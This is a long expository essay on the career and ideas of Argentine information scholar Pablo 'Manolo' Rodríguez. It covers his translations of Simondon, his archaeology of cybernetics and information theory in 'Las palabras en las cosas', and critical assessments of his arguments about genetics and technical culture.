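# The career and work of Pablo Manolo Rodríguez, Argentine scholar of information and technology

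## From communication student and journalist to researcher

Pablo Esteban Rodríguez (Buenos Aires, 1972), who publishes as Pablo "Manolo" Rodríguez, is an Argentine scholar of information and technology. He teaches at the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA) and does research for CONICET, Argentina's national research council. He studies what happened once scientists began to describe machines, living cells and societies as things that process information, and what digital platforms now do with the data people leave behind. His main book is *Las palabras en las cosas* ("Words in Things", 2019). He has also translated the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) and draws on Simondon's thinking about machines in much of his own work.

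Rodríguez has no degree in sociology, though people often call him a sociologist. According to the 2015 *Curriculum vitae* for him from the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA), he earned his first degree there in 1998, in social communication. He then earned a master's in communication, technologies and power from the Université de Paris I in 2004, and a master's in communication and culture from UBA in 2008. His closest degree to sociology is his UBA doctorate in social sciences, which he earned in 2009.

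The label probably comes from the way CONICET sorts its researchers. On CONICET's *Rodriguez, Pablo Esteban*, the council's page about him, his discipline is a single combined field, "Sociology, Social Communication and Demography". His workplace is UBA's Instituto de Investigaciones Gino Germani, which bears the name of the man who founded the university's sociology degree. CONICET's repository even files Rodriguez (2010), in *¿Tiene sentido hablar de poshumanismo?*, an article on communication theory and the government of life, under "other sociology". So the label is not absurd, but it gives a poor idea of what he does, which is largely to read scientific and philosophical texts side by side. (A near-namesake, Pablo Gustavo Rodríguez, taught anthropology at La Plata and is a different person.)

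### A text on cybernetics, 1994

Rodríguez traces his main book to a text on cybernetics that he came across in 1994, twenty-five years before the book came out, when he was a communication student at UBA. Few such texts were in circulation, he told Osorio and Polo in *Interrogar el espíritu técnico del mundo* (2021), an interview for an Ecuadorian journal. He had no e-mail, and people in Buenos Aires used computers only at the office, if at all. He went on to read Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name in 1948, and had the intuition that "there was a very strong discourse there". He says this intuition still drives him, though as an undergraduate he did not know what to do with it.

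Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Its central notion is feedback, and the usual example is a thermostat. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the sensor registers 18, a switch closes and the heater comes on. When the room warms past 20, the switch opens and the heater goes off until the room has cooled again. The heater changes the temperature, and the temperature in turn controls the heater. To correct the temperature, the device needs only the difference between the actual temperature and the chosen one, not the reason the room is cold. Wiener described a person picking up a pencil in the same terms. Eyes and muscles signal how far the hand still is from the pencil, and the nervous system acts to shrink the distance. If he was right, the engineer and the physiologist were studying the same kind of process.

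Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, supplied the other half of the vocabulary. In 1948 he published a way to measure information. His problem was how much a line or a radio channel can carry, and for that purpose he could leave the meaning of messages out altogether. What he measured was uncertainty, or more exactly how much of it a message removes. If a source can send several different messages, and each has a probability p, then the average information per message is

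H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sign Σ means adding up p log₂ p for all possible messages. The unit is the bit.

Each side of a fair coin has a probability of 0.5. Since log₂ 0.5 is −1, each side contributes 0.5 and H is exactly 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.137, and tails contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.332, so H is about 0.47 bits. Tails gives 3.32 bits of information but is rare, while heads gives only 0.15 bits because it is expected. With good coding, a long record of the bent coin's tosses therefore takes up less than half the space of an equally long record of fair ones. H does not depend on what the toss decides, whether that is who kicks off a football match or who goes to prison.

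Because the measure does not depend on meaning, it seems odd to a communication student, who has learned to ask what messages mean and to whom. It can also be applied very widely, since anything with a set of possible states and a probability for each has an H, such as a telegraph, a nerve or a strand of DNA. Rodríguez came to see the probabilities as the important part. In the interview with Osorio and Polo, he said that information comes out of statistics, a nineteenth-century tool of governments and naturalists, when it is combined with the theory of computability, the mathematical study of what a machine can calculate.

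### Newsrooms, Paris and two theses

Rodríguez wrote his undergraduate thesis on cybernetics, but his first career was in journalism. In 1997, a year before he graduated, he spent some months writing copy for two cable television channels. From September 1997 to April 2003 he worked for *Página/12*, a Buenos Aires daily, as a writer, an editor and a special correspondent in Uruguay, Paraguay and Chile. He started the UBA master's in 2000, while still at the paper, and finished it eight years later. From December 2004 to June 2005 he wrote for and edited the news website of Télam, the state news agency. He began his doctorate in 2005. In the statement of expertise he supplied to CONICET, he lists newspaper journalism first, ahead of translation and editing, and well ahead of anything academic.

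Between the two newsroom jobs, Rodríguez went to France to study with Lucien Sfez, and had to learn French in a hurry. He remembers this as "around 2002", but CONICET dates his Paris master's to 2003–2004, which fits better with his leaving *Página/12* in April 2003. Sfez was a political scientist who, as Rodríguez put it, had a whole political and epistemic theory of cybernetics. He criticized the cult of communication, and in *Critique de la communication* (1988) he had coined the word "tautism", from tautology and autism, for a state in which people mistake a representation for the reality it stands for.

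Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that he was not very impressed by the academic level and manners in Paris, though he later translated Sfez into Spanish. His more lasting discovery was Simondon, whom he first read in France and then worked on in Argentina, where Simondon was then little known.

Rodríguez had long liked French philosophy, especially Michel Foucault, who in his view "always said the right word". But he also thought that repeating Foucault had become too widespread a fashion, and that someone had to sort out which parts of the work others could use. He took up Foucault's archaeology. In *Les mots et les choses* (1966), Foucault gave the name "episteme" to the underlying order that the sciences of a period share, and "archaeology" to the work of uncovering it. In the modern episteme, which he dated from about 1800, the sciences of life, labour and language all centred on one figure,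 the human being who lives, works and speaks. Rodríguez wanted to study cybernetics archaeologically, as evidence of a change in the episteme itself.

Rodríguez defended two theses within about four months. The first, for his UBA master's, had a title that translates as "The constitution of information and communication as forms of knowledge in the twentieth century. An archaeology". Christian Ferrer, an essayist and teacher at UBA, supervised it, and Rodríguez defended it on 22 December 2008, according to the Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Tesis Comunicacion y Cultura* (2021). He defended his doctoral thesis, "Posthuman sciences and postmodern episteme", supervised by Claudia Kozak, on 28 April 2009. The Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Listado de tesis defendidas* (2009) lists its grade as "distinguida", a step below the "sobresaliente" that most of the theses there received.

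Two of his articles give the argument in brief. *El signo de la "sociedad de la información"* argues that digital technology could not have produced the "information society" without an earlier shift in what scholars understood by communication. *Episteme posmoderna y sociedades de control* (2010) develops the argument further by drawing on Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher who was Foucault's friend and reader. On Deleuze's account, a new episteme has recently emerged in which life, labour and language no longer come together in the figure of man. The word "posthuman" in the thesis title refers to this change, not to cyborgs or to improvement of the species.

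Rodríguez's thesis is weakest on the order of events. Shannon worked for a telephone company, and one could just as well say that the machines came first and the concepts followed. Rodríguez partly concedes this. Talking to Osorio and Polo about molecular biology, he said that biologists adopted the language of codes and messages with little scrutiny, and that it began to work because, from the 1970s on, they had techniques for demonstrating it. That sounds as if ideas and technology supported each other, rather than ideas coming first. The thesis can still stand, but "condition of possibility", his phrase for the conceptual shift, seems rather too strong.

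The doctoral thesis became the basis of *Las palabras en las cosas*. By his own estimate it accounts for about half of the book.

### Teaching and research posts

After returning from France, Rodríguez taught in UBA's Seminario de Informática y Sociedad, the communication degree's seminar on computing and society. Despite its name, he describes it as a course on the philosophy of technology. By 2010 he was also teaching an online seminar on media and education for Flacso, a Latin American graduate school in the social sciences.

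He took this approach in an article he wrote at about that time for a UBA magazine (Rodríguez, 2010, in *La información*). He was impatient with the debate between lovers and haters of technology because both sides treat technology as a single block whose effects people can only enjoy or suffer. He wanted to examine particular devices, the interests that met in making them, and the relations of force that made them possible. For example, he asked in what sense a distance course on an interactive platform is a "virtual classroom" if a classroom is essentially a device for passing on knowledge by requiring people to be in the same place at the same time.

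By 2015 he was working under both of his thesis supervisors, as an adjunct professor in Kozak's seminar and a teaching assistant in a course of Ferrer's. He also coordinated a group with Kozak, Ferrer, Flavia Costa and Gabriela D'Odorico. The Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Área de Tecnología, cultura y política* (2015) describes it as a space for training and research on the cultural, social and political sides of technology, above all of communication technology. By May 2025 he was an associate professor, one rank below full professor, in a course called Técnica, Cultura y Sociedad. *Técnica*, a word that covers tools, machines and the skill of using them, has replaced computing in the title and is closer to what the older seminar taught.

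His CONICET post is separate from his teaching and has its own scale of five ranks. An assistant researcher (*asistente*) works under supervision. An *adjunto* has shown the ability to plan and carry out research. An independent researcher (*independiente*) has produced original work of some importance and chooses and plans his own projects. The two highest ranks, *principal* and *superior*, are for people who lead groups and have a wide reputation.

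Rodríguez was an assistant researcher at CONICET in 2015. The biographical note in *Se naturalizó que los Estados y las corporaciones recopilen datos* (Pirrotta, Lerman and Batyk, 2025), an interview from December 2025, gives his rank as *adjunto*, but CONICET's page from January 2026 lists him as an independent researcher. CONICET should be the more reliable source on its own staff, and the magazine probably reused an old note, since it mentions no book of his later than 2019. *Adjunto* is also ambiguous, because it can mean a rank of professor, which he held at UBA.

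His research has moved from biology towards platforms. Between 2010 and 2014 he directed two UBA projects on the body and medicine, the second of them on Argentine biobanks, which store human tissue and other samples for research. His CONICET page still lists keywords from that period (biotechnology, bioart and information theory), but it now gives his speciality as "critical studies of digital platforms". His current topic is data, algorithms and platforms after the pandemic, which he studies using Simondon's theory of individuation, the process by which an individual thing, living being or person comes to be. If he applies the theory literally, he asks how users and platforms take shape through their dealings with each other, rather than treating either as already formed.

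When Lago Martínez, Gendler and Méndez (2025), in *Sociedad y tecnologías digitales*, brought Rodríguez together with three other researchers on 12 May 2025, he was finishing a project proposal and trying to work out what his group would contribute. He said he kept reaching an answer that was "a little disappointing", which was that a common theoretical framework for these changes is very hard to build. People talked about the information society for fifty years and have talked about platforms for only twenty, and labels such as platform capitalism, surveillance capitalism and algorithmic capitalism have multiplied. "If there are more than ten capitalisms, we have a problem," he said. His own starting point was still Foucault and the question of how social practices form people as subjects of a certain kind. Without that question, he argued, an economic account of the platforms would not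 explain why people took to constant communication so fervently.

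## Translating Simondon and the idea of technical culture

In 2007 the Buenos Aires publisher Prometeo issued *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos*, Rodríguez and Margarita Martínez's Spanish translation of Simondon's book about machines. Simondon had defended the book in 1958 as his secondary doctoral thesis. None of his books had appeared in Spanish before, although there was already some commentary on his work. The Spanish journal *Eikasia* published Pelayo Perez's *El caso Simondon* (2006) in January 2006. The same year, the Colombian philosopher Jorge William Montoya Santamaría published a full study of Simondon, whose books most of its readers could not yet read. Rodríguez recalled this in his introduction to the study's second edition, *La individuación y la técnica en la obra de Simondon* (2019).

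In 2017, in La Nación's *Gilbert Simondon, el filósofo que supo anticiparnos*, Rodríguez counted six more books by Simondon that had appeared in Spanish since 2007, most of them from the publisher Cactus. Simondon's book on machines did not appear in English until 2017. Rodríguez had helped to start Simondon's popularity but seemed a little puzzled by it, since Simondon was long dead, had cited very few people and had ignored the political quarrels of the 1960s. Héctor Giuliano, who directed the engineering journal *Tecnología & Sociedad* (2015), called Rodríguez a pioneer of Simondon studies in Argentina. By 2019 there were enough readers of Simondon in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia to form a Latin American network, Relés.

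### Ignorance of machines as alienation

Simondon complains that culture has set itself up as a defence against machines. Educated people tend to regard a machine as a tool with a use but no meaning, and so rank it below a painting or a poem. Or they regard it as a threat, a robot with a will of its own, though they would never attribute intentions to a figure in a painting. Technocrats, by contrast, worship machines. Simondon describes a machine as a human gesture fixed in a structure that functions, and he thinks all these people miss what is human in machines because they don't know how machines work.

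Simondon calls this ignorance alienation, a word that most of his readers knew from Marx. For Marx, workers are alienated because they sell their labour to people who own the machines. Simondon does not deny this, but he looks for an earlier cause. When Rodríguez (2007) presented the translation in an Argentine journal, he explained that Simondon attributes alienation more to the split between manual and intellectual work than to unequal ownership. On this view, an owner who knows only what a machine earns is as cut off from it as a worker who knows only which lever to pull. A change of owner therefore reduces alienation only if it helps people understand the machines.

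Simondon's remedy is technical culture, in which knowing how an engine works is as much a part of education as knowing Plato. He tried this as a schoolteacher, having pupils of ten and eleven take apart and rebuild a car engine, including handling the ignition and fuel. When someone objected that this was dangerous, he replied that a fifty-year-old who does not understand the engine is more dangerous than a ten-year-old who does. In 1953 he drew up a reform of the whole school system that would have abolished the division between humanist and technical education. He thought people should relate to machines as a conductor relates to an orchestra, which requires knowing what each instrument can do, but he did not expect his pupils to become mechanics.

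### The engine and its cooling fins

For Simondon, knowing a machine means knowing how its kind has developed, and one of his main examples is the petrol engine. In an early engine, each part did its job at one moment of the cycle and was then supposed to have no effect on the others. He calls such a machine "abstract" because it is still close to a diagram in which the designer has solved each problem separately. In a later, "concrete" engine, the parts constantly affect each other. *The Process of Concretization*, the English version of his chapter on the subject, describes some of these effects. The shapes of the piston and other parts give a certain compression ratio, which requires a certain ignition timing. The shape and metal of the cylinder head also affect the temperature of the spark plug's electrodes, which affects the ignition and so the entire cycle.

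The cooling fins show the same change in a single part. Burning fuel heats the cylinder head and pushes against it. At first the fins were added only to shed heat, and the head had to be thick enough to withstand the pressure by itself. In a later design the fins also act as ribs that stiffen the head, so the metal between them can be thinner and pass heat to the air more quickly. Simondon calls this kind of development concretization.

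In *Vida, técnica y naturaleza en el pensamiento de Gilbert Simondon*, Vaccari (2010) discusses another of Simondon's examples, a power-station turbine by the French engineer Jean-Claude Guimbal. Guimbal put the generator inside the water pipe, next to the turbine, and surrounded it with oil. The oil insulates and lubricates the generator and carries off its heat, while the water drives the turbine and cools the oil. This cooling lets the generator be small enough to fit in the pipe, though it would overheat and destroy itself anywhere else. Simondon uses the term "associated milieu" for surroundings that a machine needs and partly creates.

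The more concretized design does not always win in the market. Andrea Gavarini points out in Giuliano's journal that, by this standard, a water-cooled car's separate cooling system leaves a "residue of abstraction" that an air-cooled car does not have. Yet almost all carmakers switched to water cooling.

### Individuation and information

Concretization is the technical version of a wider process, individuation, the subject of Simondon's main thesis. Simondon starts from the process by which an individual comes to be, whereas philosophers had usually started from the finished individual and asked what made it the one it is. His model is the growth of a crystal. A solution that holds more dissolved salt than it can stably keep may stay liquid until a small seed crystal drops in. Salt then settles on the seed in layers until the excess is gone. Crystal and solution change together, so the individual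 never forms apart from its surroundings. A living being, unlike a crystal, does not settle into a final form. It keeps some of its tensions unresolved and goes on changing. People also go on changing together, in groups and through the things they make.

Shannon's measure of information depends only on the probabilities of the possible messages, whereas Simondon cares about what happens to the receiver. A seed crystal dropped into a supersaturated salt solution makes the salt crystallize, but the same seed dissolves in fresh water. The seed informs only the first liquid, because only that liquid was ready to take on a form. At a 1962 colloquium that he organized near Paris and Wiener attended, Simondon said that information is a process that causes an event in the receiver, not a thing that someone can own or carry. He thought cybernetics had made information the great subject of future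 science, but he objected that it had turned information into a substance.

Rodríguez considers this definition fundamental now that the appropriation of information has become so important. It is not quite fair as a criticism of Shannon, because H is a property of a set of probabilities and no more a substance than an average is. Simondon's concept has no unit, so an engineer could not use it to calculate how much a telephone line can carry. Shannon and Simondon were answering different questions, and problems arise when people use Shannon's measure to answer Simondon's.

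In *La importancia de la obra de G. Simondon para la filosofía contemporánea*, Rodríguez (2019) sums up individuation as two questions that one can ask of anything: what inside and outside are taking shape, and what they become once they interact. He applies these questions to social networks. He writes that there has never been so much "social bond", despite complaints that networks make everyone more individualistic, and that devices play a growing part in binding people together. He would therefore ask what sort of individual the networks produce, rather than whether the individual is winning out over society.

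This is useful, but the article claims too much for Simondon. Rodríguez lists eight current movements, from art made with living tissue to feminist theories of matter, for which he thinks Simondon is indispensable. Some of them do draw on him. The Italian political philosopher Paolo Virno, for example, openly builds on Simondon. But Rodríguez also credits Simondon with opening the way for speculative realism, "however much" its members cite him. Speculative realism is a recent movement against the idea that people know only their own representations, and its resemblance to Simondon's work does not show that he influenced it.

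### Heidegger, Marx and the limits of education

Carl Mitcham, a historian of the philosophy of technology, divided the field into engineers, who explain the world on the model of machines, and humanists, who question machines from outside. Simondon is supposed to belong with the engineers and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger with the humanists, but Rodríguez argued in a 2010 article comparing the two that neither fits. Heidegger questioned technology from outside, but he held humanism partly responsible for it, because defining man as the rational master of nature led logically to treating nature as a store of energy. Simondon knew machines from the inside, but he criticized technocrats as harshly as romantics, and he wanted a better humanism.

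Heidegger feared that cybernetics would mechanize language, which he considered the most human thing of all, while Simondon objected only that it took the likeness between living beings and machines too far. The article ends by contrasting a windmill on a plain, which Mitcham had described much as Heidegger might have, with Simondon's telephone exchange. Simondon found the exchange beautiful when it was working because each light stood for somebody waiting for something or about to hear news. The comparison is lovely, though the difference is perhaps one of taste more than argument.

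By 2015 Rodríguez was calling Simondon the greatest philosopher of technology of the twentieth century, but he had also become more critical of him. *Amar a los aparatos* ("Loving Devices", 2015) takes up an objection by Andrea Bardin, another interpreter of Simondon, that technical activity appears in Simondon's work where one would expect conflict. Simondon treats alienation as a failure of education that better education can repair. But by his own account, schools separated manual from intellectual knowledge, and industrial capitalism then took advantage of the gap. Teaching alone is unlikely to end ignorance if somebody profits from it. Rodríguez concludes that technical culture will not come from educational reform alone, and that it must be "compatible" with a political, economic and social critique.

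He borrows part of that critique from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. A technical problem usually has several workable solutions, and the one that becomes standard also serves somebody's interest. Feenberg calls this built-in interest the "technical code". An assembly line, for example, makes cars but also takes control over the pace of work away from the workers. Rodríguez uses the Soviet Union as an example of a revolution that changed who owned the technology without changing its technical code.

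The claim that education is not enough is convincing. A programmer may understand exactly how her company's software ranks job applicants and still have no power to change it, because the company owns the code. The Soviet factories are the opposite case, where ownership changed but the work stayed much the same. Rodríguez's positive proposal is weaker, because "compatible" is a very low standard and he does not say who would change the technical code, or how. He is more concrete in the La Nación article, where he suggests that Simondon's arguments support free software and open code. That example depends on both halves of his claim, since people need a licence that lets them read and change the code and must also have learned how.

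Simondon also believed that machines develop by a logic of their own, which economic and social demands can only disturb. He wrote that the more a car has to satisfy its users, the more outside demands weigh on its essential features. Rodríguez sees a danger here that technology becomes a second nature that politics cannot reach. Vaccari thinks that concretization fails as a general theory of how technology develops. His counter-example is the computer, which is one of the most successful machines but is abstract in the sense that it brings together separate functions. He argues that its history owes more to materials and manufacturing methods than to the mutual adjustment of its parts. He also argues that if concretization governed technology, inventors would converge on a small number of objects, but they keep recombining existing technologies into new ones.

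One could reply that concretization still describes computer hardware, since heat, timing and layout on a modern chip depend on one another as closely as the parts of Simondon's engine do. But software engineers work hard to keep functions separate, so Vaccari seems to be right that concretization describes some machines and not technology in general. His deeper objection is that Simondon treats human beings and technology as existing separately before they interact, although toolmaking probably helped to shape the human brain. Neither objection defeats Simondon's case for technical culture, because people can be ignorant of a machine however it developed.

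### Other translations and editing

Rodríguez and Vaccari later edited *Amar a las máquinas* ("Loving Machines", Prometeo, 2015), a collection on culture and technology in Simondon, with Javier Blanco and Diego Parente. Rodríguez and Blanco wrote the chapter on Simondon's theory of information, and other contributors discussed his ideas on education and compared his account of alienation with Marx's.

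Besides Simondon and Sfez, Rodríguez has translated Foucault and Maurizio Lazzarato, an Italian philosopher who writes on work and power. The biographical note in *Ciencia, tecnología y sociedad en Argentina y Latinoamérica* (2020), a round table he chaired, lists these translations and *La salud inalcanzable* (2017), a book on medicine he edited with Flavia Costa.

Some other credits are less certain because the note doesn't mention them. They are an afterword to the Spanish edition of a book on Simondon by the French philosopher Muriel Combes (Cactus, 2017), a preface to *La hipótesis cibernética* by the French collective Tiqqun, and work for the Buenos Aires magazine *Artefacto* and for Ludión, a research group on art and technology. Costa does belong to Ludión, and Rodríguez did read *Artefacto*, whose first issue, in 1996, included the Heidegger lecture on language and technology that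 he repeatedly cites.

The round table was part of a dossier on science, technology and society in Latin America that Rodríguez coordinated for issue 22 of *Argumentos*, the journal of the Instituto Gino Germani, in October 2020. According to Martín Unzué's *Editorial* (2020), the subject attracted unusual interest because of the pandemic, and the dossier had ten articles, on subjects as different as the seed industry and contraceptive implants. The four participants met by video on 9 September. Rodríguez asked what they had learned from the pandemic and whether open technologies and citizen science could make knowledge more democratic. Costa's answer came close to the idea of technical culture, as she wanted people to deal with the sciences and technologies in their daily lives, as well as the humanities and the arts. Gabriela D'Odorico, who teaches philosophy, thought people had so far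 learned "rather little".

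## Information as the shared idea of post-war science

While he was translating Simondon, Rodríguez also wrote two books about information. In the 144-page *Historia de la información*, Rodriguez (2012) tells three histories of very different lengths. The longest covers information before anyone called it that. It goes back to Plato, who was unusual for his time in writing down the kind of argument that Athenians had aloud. A shorter history starts less than two centuries ago, with new means of transport and communication. The third is so recent that people are still writing it.

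Rodríguez adapted the title of *Las palabras en las cosas* (2019) from *Las palabras y las cosas* ("Words and Things"), the Spanish title of Foucault's *Les mots et les choses*, replacing "and" with "in". Foucault's title treats words and things as separate, and he thought that from about 1800 man connected them. Rodríguez thinks the words have since moved inside the things. Lorca (2020), who interviewed Rodríguez for his old newspaper, *Página/12*, took the title to mean that language has become independent of human beings and has spread to computers, algorithms and molecules.

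Jimmy Ortiz Palacios (2019), in his review of *Las palabras en las cosas*, calls its eleven chapters "cantos" and admires the book for not offering a systematic logic. This praise is odd, because the book has an argument that readers can follow step by step.

### From man to information

Rodríguez starts from Foucault's modern episteme, in which biology, economics and philology (the sciences of life, labour and language) met in the figure of man, who was both the one studying and the one studied. Foucault ended his book by guessing that some event, which he could not identify, might one day erase this figure. Rodríguez proposes cybernetics as that event. In his review of *Las palabras en las cosas*, Marco Ferrari (2020) reads the book as an attempt to identify the event and map what came after it.

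But he begins the story earlier, with statistics, for which he relies on *The Taming of Chance* by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking. Nineteenth-century governments counted births and crimes, physicists averaged over molecules, and biologists counted offspring. Statistics interests Rodríguez because, as he told Lorca, the signs in it arrange themselves. For example, in one of his pea experiments, Gregor Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, which is close to three to one. The ratio reveals an order in heredity, although Mendel had never seen a gene and nobody meant anything by the ratio. Somebody had to decide which seeds were wrinkled, but the pattern does not depend on that person as the meaning of a sentence depends on a speaker.

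Reviewers disagree about this step. Foucault's epistemes replace one another in sharp breaks, and critics have long asked how one turns into the next. Juan Manuel Heredia (2020), in his review of *Las palabras en las cosas*, thinks the history of statistics answers that objection because it continues across the break and connects the two sides. Ferrari notices the same continuity but is less satisfied. If the first signs of the new order go back to around 1800, they are as old as the modern episteme, and Rodríguez admits that such continuity is foreign to Foucault's method but doesn't discuss it much further. Ferrari's argument is stronger. Foucault held that a culture has only one episteme at a time. If statistics already belonged to the next one in 1830, Europe had two, and an episteme is then one tendency among several. That may well describe the nineteenth century more accurately, but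 it departs from Foucault's account.

Next, Rodríguez derives information theory from statistics and the theory of computability. Early in the twentieth century the German mathematician David Hilbert asked whether a mechanical procedure could settle every mathematical question. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that no such machine could do this. The derivation from statistics is sound, since Shannon's measure of information, H, has the same form as entropy in statistical physics. The derivation from computability is doubtful, because Shannon's theorems of 1948 do not use Turing's machine. Mathematicians joined the two theories only in the 1960s, when Andrei Kolmogorov and others measured the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Computability explains the computer better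 than it explains Shannon's measure, but Rodríguez needs the computer because he thinks that mathematics stopped merely representing the world and began to act in it.

The idea then spread through the Macy Conferences, closed meetings that an American medical foundation held between 1946 and 1953. Von Foerster's *Las semillas de la cibernética* (1991) names the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead among the participants, along with Wiener and John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer. Rodríguez complained to Lorca that almost no history of science gives these meetings the attention they deserve. This is true of general histories, but the historian Steve Heims published a book about the conferences in 1991.

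Molecular biology arrived "from the side", as Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo. The cyberneticians had connected information with the nervous system but hardly with heredity. The metaphor of heredity as writing is much older than cybernetics, and Rodríguez gives some of its history in an article from the same year as the book (Rodríguez, 2019, in *La semiosis “social” de las biomoléculas*). In 1943, five years before Shannon published, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger lectured on what he called the "code-script" in the chromosomes, which he compared to an architect's plan and the builder's labour in one. Johan Miescher, the Swiss doctor who first isolated what is now called nucleic acid, had already compared heredity to an alphabet in the nineteenth century.

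After the war, biologists added the idea that information flows. Under the "central dogma" of Francis Crick, who with James Watson had described the structure of DNA, information passes from DNA to RNA to protein and cannot pass back out of the protein. The cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, which biologists call transcription, and then builds a protein to match the RNA, which they call translation. In the early 1960s François Jacob and Jacques Monod added feedback. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and blocks the genes for digesting lactose. When lactose is present, a product of it pulls the repressor off and the cell makes the enzymes that digest lactose. Once the enzymes have used up the lactose, the repressor returns to the DNA and blocks the genes again. The feedback works like that of Wiener's thermostat, and Rodríguez remarks that it looks much more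 like a system of production than like a text.

Four chapters of the book trace the ideas of information, organization, communication and system through other sciences. The chapter on information discusses molecular biology alongside the sociology of "post-industrial" society, whose authors expected services to replace goods and social change to become predictable. The chapter on organization covers the cognitive sciences, which at first treated the brain as a fixed program and later as a network that reorganizes itself. The chapter on system moves from the social theorists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann to immunology. The chapter on communication covers gesture, personal space and family therapy. Rodríguez calls these theories the most "humanist" because their authors distrusted technological determinism, but he finds the new order in them too. He takes the therapist Paul Watzlawick's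 statement that one cannot not communicate to mean that somebody can record and encode anything a person does.

Rodríguez concludes that man has lost his place at the centre. He gave Osorio and Polo "almost a mathematical formula" for this: the human was the point where life, labour and language intersected, so if each can combine directly with another, nothing human is left over. Possible examples are the genetic code, which joins life to language; software, which joins language to labour; and biotechnology, which joins labour to life. The formula does not work as mathematics, however, because three circles can overlap in pairs and still share a middle. Rodríguez needs the stronger claim that scientists no longer use the middle, and he bases that claim on the survey of sciences rather than on the formula.

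### Two bits per base

Shannon's measure is easy to apply to DNA. The molecule is a chain of four bases, A, C, G and T. If all four are equally likely, each has a probability of ¼, and the information per base is

H = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits

The number of bits in a DNA sequence does not show what the sequence does. The stretch of DNA that specifies one of the protein chains in human haemoglobin has 444 bases, or 888 bits. In sickle-cell disease, one base is changed from A to T. The protein then has one wrong amino acid (one of the units that make up proteins), and red blood cells bend out of shape when oxygen is low. The altered gene also has 888 bits, as does a random shuffle of the same 444 bases, which would almost certainly make nothing useful to the body.

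A gene's effect depends partly on the genetic code, which matches each triplet of bases with an amino acid, and partly on the cell. The linguist Roman Jakobson thought the triplets were literally like words. Rodríguez reports a later version of this view, which holds that the signs are arbitrary and that there is no chemical reason for A to pair with T. He should have challenged the claim about A and T, which pair because their shapes fit and they form hydrogen bonds. The link between a triplet and its amino acid is closer to a convention, since it depends on adaptor molecules that might have been different. Rodríguez also reports doubts from Wolfgang Raible, who objected that genetics has nothing corresponding to a speaker and a hearer, and Umberto Eco, who asked whether the code was a real phenomenon or only the geneticists' cipher for what they observe.

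Rodríguez attributes the idea that molecules communicate to the scientists who study them. "I'm not saying that biomolecules communicate," he told Osorio and Polo. This is reasonable for an archaeologist in Foucault's sense, since Foucault did not have to decide whether nineteenth-century philologists were right. But Rodríguez does not always limit himself to reporting what biologists say; he also offers them a theory of signs. His article, which came out of work with the biologist Diego Ferreiro, recommends a better model of how molecules signify, taken from the Argentine semiotician Eliseo Verón. In this model, meaning lies in the process of production, so the folding of a protein matters more than its sequence of letters. Rodríguez cautiously puts "social" in quotation marks and does not claim that life really is language.

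### A shared word or a shared order

If biologists, psychologists and sociologists meant different things by "information", they would share a vocabulary but not an order of knowledge, and Rodríguez would not have found an episteme. Ferrari comes close to this objection. He thinks the book fully achieves its aim of analysing the period as completely as possible, and he calls it an obligatory stop for anyone working on these subjects. But he wants a more epistemological approach, in which the unity of the sciences can be considered while preserving what is singular in each. He points to biologists who used cybernetic terms for years and have since broken with molecular biology's picture of the living being.

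Philosophers of biology disagree about what "information" means even within biology. In 1958 Crick defined it narrowly, as the specification of the order of amino acids in a protein. Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that a gene codes for a protein chain in this sense, but denies that it codes for a nose or a temperament. Paul Griffiths has argued that genes have no special status as carriers of information in Shannon's sense. The temperature of a turtle's nest, for instance, carries information about the sex of the hatchlings just as a gene may carry information about eye colour. John Maynard Smith thought that genes carry meaningful instructions, because natural selection has favoured them for their effects. Sahotra Sarkar doubted that talk of information explained much.

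Rodríguez could answer that an episteme does not require a shared doctrine. Foucault's economists and philologists did not have one, and if information is central to the post-war episteme, we might expect a long dispute over what it is. But this answer would make both agreement and disagreement count as support for his claim.

A better test of the idea is whether it helped scientists when they took it from one field to another. One elegant attempt in genetics, in 1957, turned out to be wrong. Four bases make 64 triplets, but proteins use only 20 amino acids, and Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an explanation. A cell has to read the triplets with nothing marking where one ends and the next begins. To prevent misreading, they reasoned, the code should leave out AAA, CCC, GGG and TTT, which leaves 60, and should use only one triplet from each set of three rotations, such as ACG,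 CGA and GAC, which leaves 20. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put RNA made only of U, the RNA counterpart of T, into a cell extract and obtained a chain of the amino acid phenylalanine. This showed that one of the excluded triplets did code for an amino acid. Biochemists, rather than coding theorists, went on to work out the rest of the code.

Feedback was much more useful, since it gave Jacob and Monod a way to think about the repressor. Biologists also now routinely use Shannon's bits to compare the sites where proteins attach to DNA. So in genetics the borrowing sometimes changed what people looked for and found, not just the words they used. This is harder to say of post-industrial sociology or the study of gestures, where an author could often replace "information" with "knowledge" or "signal" and lose little. Rodríguez has documented many borrowings with very unequal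 results, but it remains a hypothesis that one underlying order explains them all.

### Who owns a sequence

Rodríguez draws a political conclusion from the biology. If DNA controls the whole development of a living thing, it makes sense to sequence it and turn the sequences into property, because the owner of a sequence owns a piece of some future drug or therapy. In his 2010 article for the UBA magazine, Rodríguez added that research agencies reinforced the theory by putting all their resources into DNA. But research on epigenetics, the study of changes in how cells use their DNA without any change in its sequence, suggests that the cell and its surroundings regulate DNA. If so, an owner would need "an entire ecosystem", he told Osorio and Polo, and that is much harder to own.

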